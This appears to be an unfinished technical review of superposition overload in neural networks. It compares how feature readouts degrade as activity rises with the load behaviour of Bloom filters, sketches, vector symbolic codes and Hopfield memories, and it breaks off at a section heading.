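# Overload of superposed computation when too many features are active at once

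## Features, superposition and the overload question

Superposition, in the study of neural networks, is the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions. A layer turns its input into a list of d numbers, called its activation, where d is the layer's width. These numbers define an arrow in d-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in that space. At most d directions can be at right angles to one another, so if a layer represents more than d features, some of their directions must overlap. The overlap causes little error when few features are active on any one input. Overload occurs when so many are active at once that the overlaps add up and the network, or a researcher who reads its activations, misidentifies which features are present. The open question is what happens when a network trained on inputs with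 few active features is given inputs with many.

### Features and readouts

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, use the newspaper headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" as an example. It is about tennis, mentions Djokovic, mentions Nadal, concerns a championship match, describes an event in England and reports a decisive victory. These six features are active, and nearly all others are inactive. The activity, k, is the number of features active on one input, and m is the total number that the layer can represent. The definition of a feature is less settled. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the main origin of the present theory, considered three working definitions and did not firmly commit to any.

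Layers with more features than dimensions are easy to find. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) point to the image classifier ResNet-18, which computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions, and the language model Llama 3 8B, which computes scores for more than 128,000 vocabulary items from 4,096 dimensions.

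Most of the theory assumes that features add linearly, so that an activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by a value for how strongly that feature is present. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates this assumption from a stronger one, that a simple projection can recover each value. The first assumption fits many features but not all. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites language models that place the days of the week on a circle, which a single direction cannot capture.

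The projection of the activation onto a feature's direction is that feature's readout. Suppose every direction v has length 1 and write a for the values. The readout of feature j is then

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all other features i.

The term aⱼ is the feature's own value. The sum is interference, to which every other active feature contributes its value times its overlap with feature j. Inactive features have value zero, so they contribute nothing. Feature j is classified as active if the readout exceeds a threshold. Interference can push an inactive feature over the threshold (a false positive) or pull an active one below it (a miss).

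If the directions are random and k features are active with value 1, the sum has a typical size of √(k/d). The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, so each of the d coordinates has an average square of 1/d. If the axes are rotated so that one lies along a fixed direction, the overlap between a random direction and the fixed one is a single coordinate, so its typical size is 1/√d. The sum has about k such terms, some positive and some negative. As in a random walk, their average squares add, giving the sum an average square of about k/d. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, derived the exact distribution for random Gaussian directions. Readouts of inactive features scatter around 0 and readouts of active features around 1, both with a spread close to √(k/d).

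Suppose the width is 4,096, there are 100,000 features with random directions, and the threshold is 0.5. With 40 features active, the interference has a spread of about 0.1, so the threshold is five spreads away and the expected number of false positives across all features is 0.02. With 100 active, it is about 70. With 400 active, it is about 5,500, and about 22 of the 400 active features are missed. The spread of the interference only triples between 40 and 400 active features, but errors grow much faster because they come from the thin tail of a bell curve, where a modest widening puts far more of the curve past a fixed threshold. The number of errors therefore rises steeply as more features become active, but without a sudden jump.

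Feature directions in trained networks are not random, and Svozil (2025), in *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy*, describes √(k/d) only as an average benchmark for random codes. If the overlaps of the active features share a sign, the terms add instead of partly cancelling, and the interference can grow in proportion to k. The benchmark is still useful, however. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that in strong superposition, well-represented features have overlaps of about 1/√d, as random ones would. Weakly represented features overlap more, so they probably fail when fewer features are active.

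### Three vectors in a plane

The smallest useful example has three features in two dimensions. Each feature has a vector of length 1, and the vectors are 120 degrees apart, so any two have an overlap of −0.5. Shi and colleagues use this arrangement, which also appears in trained toy networks. In this example, each active feature has the value 1, and a feature counts as active when its readout exceeds 0.25.

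| Features active | Length of the activation | Readouts of active features | Readouts of inactive features | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0, 0, 0 | All right |
| One | 1 | 1 | −0.5, −0.5 | All right |
| Two | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 | All right |
| Three | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | – | All three missed |

When two features are active, the readout for each is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which still clears the threshold. When three are active, each readout falls to 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The three vectors sum to zero, so the activation is the same as for an input with no active features, and no readout can distinguish the two inputs.

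So overload can be abrupt, and it can look the same as no features being active. The length of the activation gives no warning, because it is 1 whether one or two features are active. As the number of active features rises from one to three, their raw readouts fall steadily from 1 to 0.5 to 0, but the threshold turns this decline into a jump from no errors to three. The thresholded decisions alone therefore give no warning either.

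The example is a special case, because the complete cancellation depends on a symmetric arrangement and equal values. With random directions, the length of the activation grows roughly as √k, so an overloaded input produces an unusually long activation and many false positives. The signs of the overlaps determine whether overload cancels the activation or produces false positives.

### Why sparsity makes superposition pay

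An even smaller case, also worked out by Shi and colleagues, mostly explains why training produces overlap even though overlap causes errors. Two features share a single dimension, one pointing in the positive direction and one in the negative. Each is independently active with probability p, and has value 1 when active. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, reads both features correctly unless both are active, in which case they cancel and both are missed. The expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and giving up on the other has an expected squared error of p. Sharing therefore gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. At p = 1%, the error is fifty times lower.

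Elhage and colleagues let small networks find such arrangements by training. Their synthetic inputs are lists x of m feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood. A matrix W compresses the list into d numbers, h = Wx, with d smaller than m. The same matrix, transposed, reads the values back out, followed by a bias b and a ReLU:

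x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's assigned importance. The columns of W are the feature directions, so they can be inspected directly. Superposition never lowers the loss without the ReLU, which removes negative interference on inactive features. A negative bias also removes small positive interference, but it slightly shrinks the true values.

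With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on dense inputs stores the two most important features at right angles and drops the other three. As the inputs become sparser, it stores more features and lets them overlap. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, reports results for a larger version of the same model, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. These networks drop most features at a sparsity of 70% or less and keep all 100 at 98%.

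Elhage and colleagues call some of these changes phase changes, because a feature's place in the network can change abruptly as the training sparsity varies. Overload is a different kind of abrupt change, because it occurs in a single trained network as its inputs get denser, whereas a phase change is a change in which arrangement training selects.

The toy model does, however, give a reason to expect trouble from dense inputs. The training loss is a sum of terms, one for each number of active features, weighted by how often inputs with that many active features occur. As sparsity rises, the terms for zero and one active feature dominate. With 100 features at 98% sparsity, an input has two active features on average, and only about one input in 29,000 has ten or more. Errors on those inputs have almost no weight in the average loss that training minimises. An arrangement that does well with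 one, two and three active features can therefore be the best one available even if it fails badly with ten.

This reasoning relies on features activating independently. In real text they activate in groups, and the number of active features probably varies far more between ordinary inputs than in the toy data. A language model may therefore have had much more training on inputs with many active features than the toy networks did.

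### Storing features and computing with them

Networks have to compute new features from old ones as well as store them. Elhage and colleagues tested this by training networks to output the absolute value of each input feature, which could now be negative. Computing each absolute value separately takes two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative, so 40 neurons would serve 20 features. On sparse inputs, networks with 40 neurons and 100 features learned to share neurons among features and computed useful approximations for more than 40 of them. In one recurring pattern, one neuron served two features and another suppressed the resulting unwanted output.

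Computation can be more fragile than storage. Following the set-up of Li and colleagues, a neuron that should fire only if features i and j are both active adds their two readouts and fires when the sum exceeds 1.5. Without interference the sum is 0, 1 or 2, so the margin is 0.5, the same as for a single feature with a threshold of 0.5. But the neuron picks up interference along two directions, with a spread of about √(2k/d) instead of √(k/d), so it reaches any given error rate with roughly half as many active features. The conjunctions a layer computes can therefore begin to fail while the individual features are still readable. A researcher may also read a feature off an activation when no later layer uses it, and an error in that readout has no effect on what the network does.

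Theorems establish how large k can become before storage or computation must fail, and this limit depends on the decoder and the task.

### How many features, and which ones together

Suppose training inputs seldom activate more than a certain number of features, but inputs during deployment activate several times as many. As the number of active features rises, do readouts and computed outputs fail within a narrow range, and is there a measurable sign when they do?

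A distribution shift, meaning a difference between the inputs in training and those in use, may increase the number of active features, which adds terms to the sum in the readout formula. It may also bring together features that were rarely or never active together in training, which changes the overlaps in the sum, possibly without adding terms. Such unfamiliar combinations can cause errors even when few features are active.

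Training does not treat all pairs of features alike. Elhage and colleagues found that toy networks tend to place features that occur together at right angles, and to let features that seldom occur together interfere. In one experiment, they trained networks to fit six features into three dimensions. The features formed two sets of three, and the features in each set were always active together. The networks often settled on an octahedron, in which each feature of one set points exactly opposite to a feature of the other. All three features of a set can then be active without interfering with one another, but a single feature from one set and its opposite from the other cancel completely if they have the same strength. Counting active features would therefore wrongly predict more interference among the three than between the two.

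Adversarial attacks, which search for small changes to an input that make a classifier fail, are some evidence that overlaps matter in this way. In small networks with a narrow middle layer, Stevinson and colleagues compared the changes found by an automatic search with those predicted to be most damaging from the overlaps alone. The two nearly matched, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This is good evidence about harmful combinations, but because the attacks select for contributions that push in the same direction, they only weakly support conclusions about what a large, unselected set of active features would do.

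In practice, a text that activates more features will nearly always activate unfamiliar combinations of them too, so worse performance on dense or unusual inputs is not enough to show overload. An experiment would have to increase the number of active features while keeping their combinations familiar, or change the combinations while keeping the number constant. Whether inputs from a shifted distribution activate more features is a separate empirical question.

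### Estimating activity with sparse autoencoders

In a toy network, researchers know the features and can count them. In a language model, they have to estimate them, most often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each direction has a coefficient, called its latent, and most latents are zero on any one input. Training minimises the error of the rewritten activation under a penalty or limit on the number of non-zero latents. This number, called the active-latent count or L0, is the usual stand-in for k.

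The latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are an imperfect stand-in for a model's features. Researchers choose how many latents an SAE has, so the 16 million in one SAE for GPT-4, mentioned by Shi and colleagues, are not a count of GPT-4's features. One latent may merge several features, or several latents may split one. SAEs that differ only in their random starting point also learn partly different sets of latents. Peng and colleagues find more stability than this suggests. On two text-embedding models, about 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. They add that the sparsity setting has to be appropriate. Because that setting helps to determine L0, the number of latents active on an input, comparing these counts makes sense only within a single SAE.

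SAEs pose two further difficulties for studying overload. First, an SAE usually finds its latents by projection and threshold, so interference distorts its readings when many features are active. Given the cancelled activation from the three-vector example, an SAE with exactly the right three directions and the same threshold would have an L0 of zero. Second, TopK SAEs, a common design, keep a fixed number of the largest latents on every input, so their L0 cannot rise however many features are active.

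## What Bloom filters and sketches predict when overfilled

Burton Bloom introduced the Bloom filter in 1970 as a compact record of a set. Databases and computer networks use it to check quickly whether an item belongs to the set. It saves memory by letting items share bits, much as superposition saves dimensions by letting features share directions. Some attention heads in language models appear to work like Bloom filters. Unlike a trained network, a Bloom filter is simple enough that a short calculation gives its error rate at any load.

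### Filling a Bloom filter

A Bloom filter is an array of b bits, all initially 0, together with h hash functions. Each hash function maps an item to a position in the array that looks random but is always the same for that item. To add an item, the filter computes its h positions and sets those bits to 1. To check an item, the filter computes the same positions and reads the bits. If any of them is 0, the item is not in the set, because adding it would have set that bit to 1. If all of them are 1, the filter returns yes. This may be a false positive, since other items may have set all h bits between them, but the filter never misses an item that was added.

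Mitzenmacher (2018), in *A Model for Learned Bloom Filters and Related Structures*, gives the standard analysis. Each hash lands on a particular bit with probability 1/b. Adding n items takes hn hashes, and the probability that they all avoid that bit is (1 − 1/b)^(hn), which is very close to e^(−hn/b). The expected share of bits set to 1 is therefore 1 − e^(−hn/b). An item outside the set is a false positive if all h of its positions fall on bits that are 1, so

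false-positive rate ≈ (1 − e^(−hn/b))^h.

In a large array, the actual share of 1s is almost always close to its expected value, so the formula holds for nearly every filter, not only on average.

The table is for a Bloom filter with 10,000 bits and seven hash functions. Seven gives the lowest false-positive rate for 1,000 items, since the best number of hash functions, h, is about 0.69 × b/n for b bits and n items. In the last column, one query in 100 is for an item in the set.

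| Items in the filter | Bits set to 1 | False-positive rate | Yes answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30% | 0.02% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.8% | 55% |
| 2,000 | 75% | 14% | 7% |
| 4,000 | 94% | 64% | 1.5% |

The false-positive rate rises smoothly but steeply, and there is no load at which the filter breaks. While the array is nearly empty, the rate grows roughly as the seventh power of n. Going from 500 to 1,000 items multiplies it by 42, the next doubling by 17, and the one after that by about 5. The rate grows fastest, proportionally, while errors are still too rare for most users to notice. Someone who tested the filter at 500 items and again at 2,000 would see false positives go from one in 5,000 to one in seven, and might describe this as a sudden failure.

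A single query to a Bloom filter can't distinguish a false positive from an item in the set, because all seven bits it checks are 1 in both cases. The share of 1s in the whole array shows how full the filter is, but a query reads only those seven bits.

Some of the errors at high load occur because the filter was tuned for a lower load. With two hash functions instead of seven, the same array would have a higher false-positive rate at 1,000 items (3.3%), but a rate less than half as high at 4,000 (30%). The toy networks of the previous section have a similar problem because training tunes them to sparse inputs.

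### Counts instead of yes or no

The count-min sketch is closely related to the Bloom filter, and its error grows gradually. It estimates how many times each item has occurred. It has h rows of w counters, each row with its own hash function. Adding an item raises one counter in every row by 1, and the item's estimate is the smallest of its h counters. Each of those counters includes all of the item's own occurrences, plus those of any other items that share the counter, so the estimate can be too high but never too low.

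After n additions, the average excess in any one counter is at most n/w, because each addition of another item lands there with probability 1/w. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can far exceed its average. It implies that the excess in one row reaches e·n/w with probability at most 1/e, where e is about 2.72. The estimate is that far off only if all h rows are, which has probability at most e^(−h). So the error stays below e·n/w with probability at least 1 − e^(−h), and this error bound grows in proportion to the total load n.

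With seven rows of 1,429 counters, or about 10,000 counters in all, the bound rises fourfold, from 1.9 after 1,000 additions to 7.6 after 4,000. Over the same range, the Bloom filter's false-positive rate rises 79-fold.

The same collisions nevertheless produce both figures. If a user checks only whether an item has ever occurred, counting any estimate above zero as a yes, the sketch becomes a Bloom filter with a separate block of the array for each hash function. Its false-positive rate is (1 − e^(−n/w))^h, which is the Bloom filter's formula again because w = b/h. Whether overload looks gradual or steep therefore depends partly on whether the output is a raw value or a yes-or-no decision, and anyone predicting abrupt failure has to specify which they mean.

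In the sketch, an excess of 7 hardly matters for an item that has occurred a thousand times, but it is much larger than the true count of an item that has occurred once. If interference in a network behaves the same way, weakly active features should become unreadable well before strong ones.

### From bits to directions

Vector symbolic architectures connect these structures to neural networks. They assign each symbol a long random vector as its code and represent a set of symbols by the sum of their codes, an operation called bundling. In *Capacity Analysis of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Clarkson, Ubaru and Yang (2023) write bundles and Bloom filters in the same form. A list x has an entry for each of the m possible symbols, which is 1 if the symbol is in the set and 0 otherwise. This list is multiplied by a matrix whose columns are the codes, and in some cases a nonlinear step follows.

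| Memory | Entries of the codes | Vector in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Additive code | +1 or −1 at random | Sx |
| Rounded additive code | +1 or −1 at random | The sign of each entry of Sx |
| Counting Bloom filter | A few 1s, the rest 0 | Bx |
| Bloom filter | A few 1s, the rest 0 | Bx, with entries above 1 cut to 1 |

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues also begin by multiplying a list of feature values by a matrix. Their activations are additive codes with learned columns instead of random ones. One activation corresponds to one filter, the k active features to the n items in it, and the width d to the number of bits.

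For both kinds of additive code, Clarkson and colleagues show that a width proportional to k·log(m/δ) is enough to decide correctly, for every one of the m possible symbols, whether it is in the bundle. Here k is the number of symbols in the bundle and δ is the permitted probability of any mistake. This width grows only logarithmically with the number of possible symbols but linearly with the number in the bundle, as it does for a Bloom filter. The analysis leaves open how a code fails when its width is too small.

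The analogy to Bloom filters fails when codes have negative entries. A Bloom filter's codes have none, so other items can only raise a readout, and an item in the set always passes. Additive codes have entries of both signs, so other symbols can also lower a readout and cause a symbol that is present to be missed, as in the three-vector example.

The rounded code is an extreme case because its entries are always +1 or −1, however many symbols it holds. The readout of an absent symbol is therefore a sum of d random signs, with a spread of √d at any load. Clarkson and colleagues show that each entry matches a present symbol's code with a probability that exceeds one half by an amount proportional to 1/√k, so the readout of a present symbol shrinks as the bundle grows. With a fixed threshold, overload increases misses but adds hardly any false positives, the reverse of a Bloom filter. Most language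 models rescale activations to a standard length before a layer processes them. This should shrink readouts in a similar way, so misses may matter more in these models than the Bloom filter suggests.

How often a memory rounds while combining symbols also matters. If it adds nine codes and rounds once at the end, each entry of the result agrees with a given symbol's code about 64% of the time. Rounding after every addition lowers agreement with the first symbol's code to 50.2%, where chance is 50%. With this method, the first symbol's advantage over chance is 1/2^r after r symbols, so each new symbol halves it.

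### How sharp the transition is in vector codes

In *A Comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures*, Schlegel, Neubert and Protzel (2020) measured the transition for eleven architectures. For each one, they generated 1,000 random codes, bundled between 2 and 50 of them, and searched for the codes most similar to the bundle, repeating this at vector widths from 4 to 1,156. Sparse binary codes, the nearest relatives of the Bloom filter, went from very low to almost perfect accuracy over a narrow range of widths. They tentatively attribute this to the way the vector fills up with 1s. When they limited the share of 1s to one half, the transition became wider.

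For 15 codes, perfect retrieval required about 320 dimensions with sparse binary codes, 470 with additive codes and 790 with rounded codes. The sparse figure fits the Bloom filter formula well. At 320 dimensions, each code has about 18 ones, and 15 such codes fill about 57% of the vector, while a well-tuned filter is about half full.

The sparse codes lost much of their advantage on a harder task. Schlegel and colleagues also bundled 15 pairs of symbols, such as "currency" with "dollar", and recovered one member of each pair from the other. One sparse code needed 570 dimensions, up from 320, while the additive code needed 490, up from 470. Depending on the code, a load that is safe for storage may be too high for an operation on the stored symbols. In a test on recognising the language of a text, they left out another sparse code because bundling hundreds of three-letter sequences would have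 filled its vector almost completely.

The retrieval test makes overload look milder than it would be in a network. The search was given the number of codes in the bundle and always returned exactly that many. A neuron with a fixed threshold doesn't receive this number, so it can fire for far too many features or far too few.

A theory for additive codes comes from Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*. Their networks store a sequence of k symbols in one vector and then have to name the symbol at a given position. The answer is correct if the right symbol has a larger readout than all m − 1 alternatives, which happens with probability

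∫ φ(z) · Φ(z + s)^(m−1) dz, with s = √(d/k).

Here φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. The signal-to-noise ratio s is the reciprocal of the interference spread √(k/d) from the previous section. For long sequences, the result does not depend on how the entries of the codes are distributed, and simulations of several architectures matched it closely.

With 1,000 dimensions and 27 symbols, the formula gives an accuracy of 99.6% for 40 items, 85% for 100, 51% for 250 and 19% for 1,000. Guessing would be right 4% of the time. Accuracy again declines smoothly, but somewhat less steeply than in the Bloom filter. The load must grow about sixfold here to raise the error rate from 0.4% to 49%, compared with a little under fourfold in the filter.

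Frady and colleagues found that the total information recoverable from the vector peaks at nearly 0.4 bits per neuron for 27 symbols. By their formula, about a third of the answers are wrong at the load where this peak occurs. An overall score could therefore keep improving as the load rises, even though individual answers have become unreliable.

They also trained a network of 1,000 neurons to choose its own codes. Its accuracy rose only to the level of random codes, and very long training sometimes reduced accuracy at heavy loads. This was one simple network trained on random sequences, which have no structure to learn, but it is an example of training that makes a memory worse under overload.

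### The same load with different items or queries

These calculations assume that items and queries are chosen independently of the codes. An attacker can violate this assumption without adding any load. *LSM Trees in Adversarial Environments* (2025) describes attackers who add only items whose h positions are all still 0, so that every hash sets a new bit. About 1,430 such items would set every bit in the 10,000-bit filter above, and it would then return yes to every query, whereas the same number of random items would give a false-positive rate of 4%. In a test on LevelDB, a widely used database, a simple search for such items filled Bloom filters of up to 4 kilobits in about 11 seconds.

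An attacker can also exploit a filter by choosing queries. Naor and Yogev (2014), in *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments*, considered an attacker who sees only the filter's answers and uses them to choose each new query. A spammer, for example, could test addresses against a list of approved senders and then predict many more addresses that would pass. They proved that a filter much smaller than the full list can resist all efficient attackers of this kind if and only if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Their defense is to scramble every item with a secret, random-looking permutation before it reaches the filter. They also cite a result by Hardt and Woodruff that no linear sketch can keep estimating the length of its input accurately when an attacker adapts the inputs to its earlier outputs. An ordinary trained network has no secret scrambling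 step, so formulas for random directions offer little reassurance about inputs designed to exploit its overlaps.

If a filter contains a trained model, its false-positive rate can change with the queries even without an attacker. A learned Bloom filter puts a classifier in front of a small ordinary filter. The classifier scores each item and accepts those that score above a threshold. The ordinary filter holds the members that score too low, so the combined filter still never misses a member. If the classifier wrongly accepts a share α of the non-members in the queries, and the ordinary filter has a false-positive rate of β, the overall rate is α + (1 − α)β. β is nearly the same for any queries chosen without regard to the hash functions, but α depends on which non-members people ask about.

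Mitzenmacher proved that the error rate on a large test set predicts the rate on later queries if both come from the same distribution. He shows what can happen when they don't, using a set of whole numbers below one million. The set contains half of the numbers between 1,000 and 2,000 and 500 others from elsewhere, and the classifier accepts everything between 1,000 and 2,000, including about 500 non-members. It wrongly accepts about one non-member in 2,000 if the queries are spread evenly over the million numbers, one in 200 if they are spread over the first 100,000, and every non-member if they all lie between 1,000 and 2,000. The filter and its load are the same in all three cases, which supports the earlier warning that errors on unusual inputs need not mean overload.

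Measurements on real data show the same dependence. *How to Train Your Filter* (Sabale, Gatterbauer and Pandey, 2026) tested several designs on web addresses, malware and network traffic. When queries resembled the training data, learned filters had up to 100 times fewer false positives than the other designs. When a few queries recurred very often, their false positive rates ranged from 1% to over 40%, and extra memory did not reliably reduce them, because a classifier that wrongly accepts a popular item does so every time the item is queried. After the set's contents changed, retraining greatly reduced errors on network traffic, but errors on web addresses and malware generally rose. *Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* notes that an attacker can alter a few features of a rejected item until the classifier accepts it.

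Adaptive filters, which change their stored bits after each false positive, stayed reliable in tests by Sabale and colleagues. These changes depend on a lookup in the full database to identify which answers were wrong. A network that reads features from its own activations usually has no such record to check them against.

### Confident errors in a memory of limited size

Load can also mean the number of items that a network stores in its weights. A Hopfield network, an early model of associative memory, stores patterns this way and recalls one by updating its neurons repeatedly until they settle. *Neural Distributed Autoassociative Memories*, a 2017 survey by Gritsenko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, gives the critical load for dense random patterns as about 0.14 patterns per neuron. Above that load, the stored patterns are no longer stable, and the probability of accurate recall can drop to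 zero. This failure is more abrupt than that of any single-step readout above. Feedback probably contributes, since each update passes its errors on to the next.

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) applies the theory of Bloom filters to facts stored in the weights of language models. The facts it considers have no pattern, like phone numbers, so a model can only memorise them. For every plausible claim, the model outputs a confidence x, between 0 and 1, that the claim is one of these facts. The penalty is −ln x if the claim is a fact and −ln(1 − x) if it is not. The weights can hold only a limited number of bits about the facts.

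Guo and Li proved that when facts are a tiny share of all plausible claims, a model short of memory does best by giving every fact the same high confidence. It gives exactly that confidence to a share q of non-facts as well, and zero confidence to the rest. Forgetting some facts, or giving middling confidence to claims the model cannot place, is not optimal. The best strategy requires log₂(1/q) bits of memory per fact, so each additional bit per fact halves q. No threshold can remove these false positives without also rejecting all the facts.

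The prediction was tested on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained to recognise 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. As predicted, some non-facts received as much confidence as facts. The match was imperfect because the scores spread out instead of gathering at exactly two values, especially when training put little weight on facts. The networks used about 12% more information per fact than the theoretical minimum for their error rates. When Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, was fine-tuned on 10,000 random identification numbers or real book numbers, it came within 14–22% of the minimum.

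The theorem supports one half of the overload prediction, that errors can be impossible to recognise from the model's confidence. It does not support the other half, that errors appear suddenly, because q increases smoothly with the number of facts. Doubling the number of facts in the same memory changes q to its square root, for example from 1% to 10%.

The load is also of a different kind, because it is the number of facts in the weights, which does not rise when an input activates many features. A similar bound should apply to an activation if we treat it as a limited memory of which features are active. However, the theorem describes the best memory for a load known in advance, whereas overload occurs when a network trained for one level of activity is given inputs that activate more features.

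With 10,000 bits and 4,000 items, the best possible memory with no false negatives would have a false-positive rate of about 18%. A Bloom filter with the right number of hash functions for that load reaches 30%, and one designed for 1,000 items reaches 64%. Most of the gap between 18% and 64% therefore comes from using the filter at a load it was not designed for.

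## Theorems on how many active features one layer can handle

### A small chance multiplied by a million

Suppose a layer of width 4,096 stores 1,000,000 features in random directions, k of them are active with value 1, and a feature counts as active when its readout exceeds one half. Since interference has a spread of √(k/d), the threshold lies ½√(d/k) spreads above 0, and each inactive feature is a false positive with probability

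Q(½√(d/k)),

where Q(x) is the share of the standard bell curve to the right of x. Multiplying this by the number of inactive features, m − k, gives the expected number of false positives.

| Active features | Chance of a false positive, per inactive feature | Expected false positives | Inputs with no false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 in 130 million | 0.008 | 99% |
| 45 | 1 in 1.1 million | 0.9 | 40% |
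| 64 | 1 in 32,000 | 32 | Almost none |
| 128 | 1 in 430 | 2,300 | Almost none |

The activation does not depend on the directions of inactive features, so for a given activation the readouts of those features vary independently. The chance of having no false positives is therefore close to e^(−N), where N is the expected number of false positives.

A single feature's chance of a false positive rises smoothly with the number of active features, by a factor of about 300,000 between 32 and 128. The share of inputs with no false positive falls sharply, from 95% at 36 active features to 5% at 50, because the expected number of false positives per input is roughly the chance per feature multiplied by m. Nearly every input is therefore free of false positives until the chance per feature approaches one in a million, and nearly every input has many once the chance is far above that.

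For large d/k, the tail probability is roughly e^(−d/8k), so the logarithm of the expected number is roughly ln m − d/8k. The two terms balance when the expected number is near one. Around that point, a small relative change in k changes the second term by a lot. The expected number grows as about the 12th power of k, so 10% more active features triple it. The power is about 5 for a thousand features in the layer and 18 for a billion, because with more features the balance point lies further out in the tail, where the probability is more sensitive to k.

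Whether this counts as abrupt failure depends on which readouts matter. With 64 active features, almost every input has false positives, but they affect only 0.003% of the features, and misses are very rare. A later computation that uses 300 of the million features would meet a false positive on about 1% of inputs. So m should be replaced by the number of readouts that later computations use, which may be much smaller than the number of features stored.

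### Thresholds for reading and for computing

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) proved where the transition lies as layers grow, in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (another version is titled *The Ball and the Box*). In their model, each feature is on or off, each direction has d independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/d, and the k active features are chosen at random from the m. A single layer of threshold units, each with its own weights, reads the activation.

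Success can be defined in two ways. The all-correct criterion requires the probability that every output is right to approach one. The expected-count criterion requires the average number of wrong outputs to approach zero. Meeting the expected-count criterion guarantees meeting the all-correct one, but the converse does not always hold.

Two quantities set the required width:

L1 = √(2 ln k) and L0 = √(2 ln(m − k)).

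L1 is roughly how many spreads the most extreme of k readouts lies from its centre, and L0 is the same for m − k readouts. The highest inactive readout is therefore about L0·√(k/d), and the lowest active readout is about 1 − L1·√(k/d). A threshold can separate them if

d > k(L1 + L0)².

This is the width for recovering every feature, under either criterion.

The task for computation is to output every pairwise conjunction. As before, each neuron adds the readouts of its two features. It is most likely to fire wrongly when the active feature with the highest readout meets the inactive feature with the highest readout, for a total of about 1 + (L1 + L0)·√(k/d). It is most likely to stay silent wrongly for the two active features with the lowest readouts, whose total is about 2 − 2L1·√(k/d). One threshold shared by all the neurons can separate these totals if

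d > k(3L1 + L0)².

This is the all-correct width for conjunction. Both thresholds are sharp in the limit. As k and m/k grow, the probability of complete success tends to one if the width exceeds the threshold by any fixed percentage, and to zero if it falls short by any fixed percentage.

At a fixed width, the same formulas give the largest safe number of active features. The table lists the results for the example with a width of 4,096 and a million features.

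| Task and criterion | Threshold halfway between the clean values | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recover every feature | 37 | 62 |
| Compute every pairwise conjunction, all correct | 18 | 25 |
| Compute every pairwise conjunction, expected count | 15 | 23 |

Computation therefore fails at fewer active features than storage does. Between about 25 and 62 active features, one threshold unit per feature could still read off everything the layer stores, but some of the conjunctions computed directly from the same activation are wrong. The gap depends on sparsity: conjunction needs nearly four times the width of recovery when ln m is close to ln k, but hardly more width than recovery when m is vastly larger than k. The gap also comes from computing conjunctions in a single step. A decoder that first applied a threshold to every feature and then combined the clean results would need only the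 recovery width, plus another stage and a unit for every feature.

These first-order formulas are somewhat pessimistic at realistic sizes. For finite layers, Li and colleagues replace L1 and L0 with the levels that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability 1/k and 1/(m − k), respectively. In the example, this moves the centre of the transition to about 83 active features for recovery and 37 for conjunction. Most inputs already cause at least one error at the centre, so a safe load is lower.

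The best threshold depends on k, the number of active features. For recovery it is about ½ + ½(L0 − L1)·√(k/d), which rises with k because a wider spread produces more false positives than misses. A trained network usually has a fixed bias, so its threshold can't change with k. If that threshold were the best one for ten active features, about 0.58, the expected number of false positives would reach one at about 60 active features. This is later than with a threshold of ½, but earlier than if the threshold could change with k. The loss is similar to that of a Bloom filter with too many hash functions for its load, though smaller.

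The k in front of the formulas also counts active features that the layer never reads. Li and colleagues extended the model to activations that carry unrelated Gaussian content. This content widens the spread, so the total activity replaces k in front, while L1 and L0 still depend only on the features being read. If the layer reads only a quarter of the active features, it needs four times the width. An input could therefore overload a computation by activating more features that the computation doesn't use.

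### The transition is wide in layers of realistic size

Near the threshold, a few extreme readouts determine whether an input succeeds. For conjunction with the best threshold, these are the highest active readout, the highest inactive readout and the two lowest active readouts. Extremes of a normal sample vary little from one input to the next, and even less in larger samples. The range over which success is uncertain shrinks slowly relative to the threshold width, in proportion to 1/ln k.

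For m = k⁴, Li and colleagues calculated the width needed to compute conjunction entirely correctly on 99% of inputs, as a multiple of the width at the centre of the transition.

| Active features | Width for 99% success, relative to the centre |
|---|---|
| 64 | 2.20 |
| 256 | 1.75 |
| 1,024 | 1.54 |
| 16,384 | 1.35 |
| About 1 million | 1.22 |

At the central width, only about 15% of inputs are predicted to be entirely correct. Simulations agree closely with these predictions, and where they differ above the central width, the simulated layers do slightly better. With 1,024 active features, 97% of simulated inputs were entirely correct at 1.35 times the central width, 16% at the central width and 0.5% at 0.9 times the central width. At a fixed width, increasing the number of active features by a little under 50% would reduce the share of entirely correct inputs from 97% to 0.5%.

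With tens or hundreds of active features, the theory predicts that success declines steeply but not all at once. If an evaluation raised the number of active features by 10% at a time, success would decline over several increments. With much larger increments, the decline would look sudden, as with the Bloom filter.

### Why errors come in bursts

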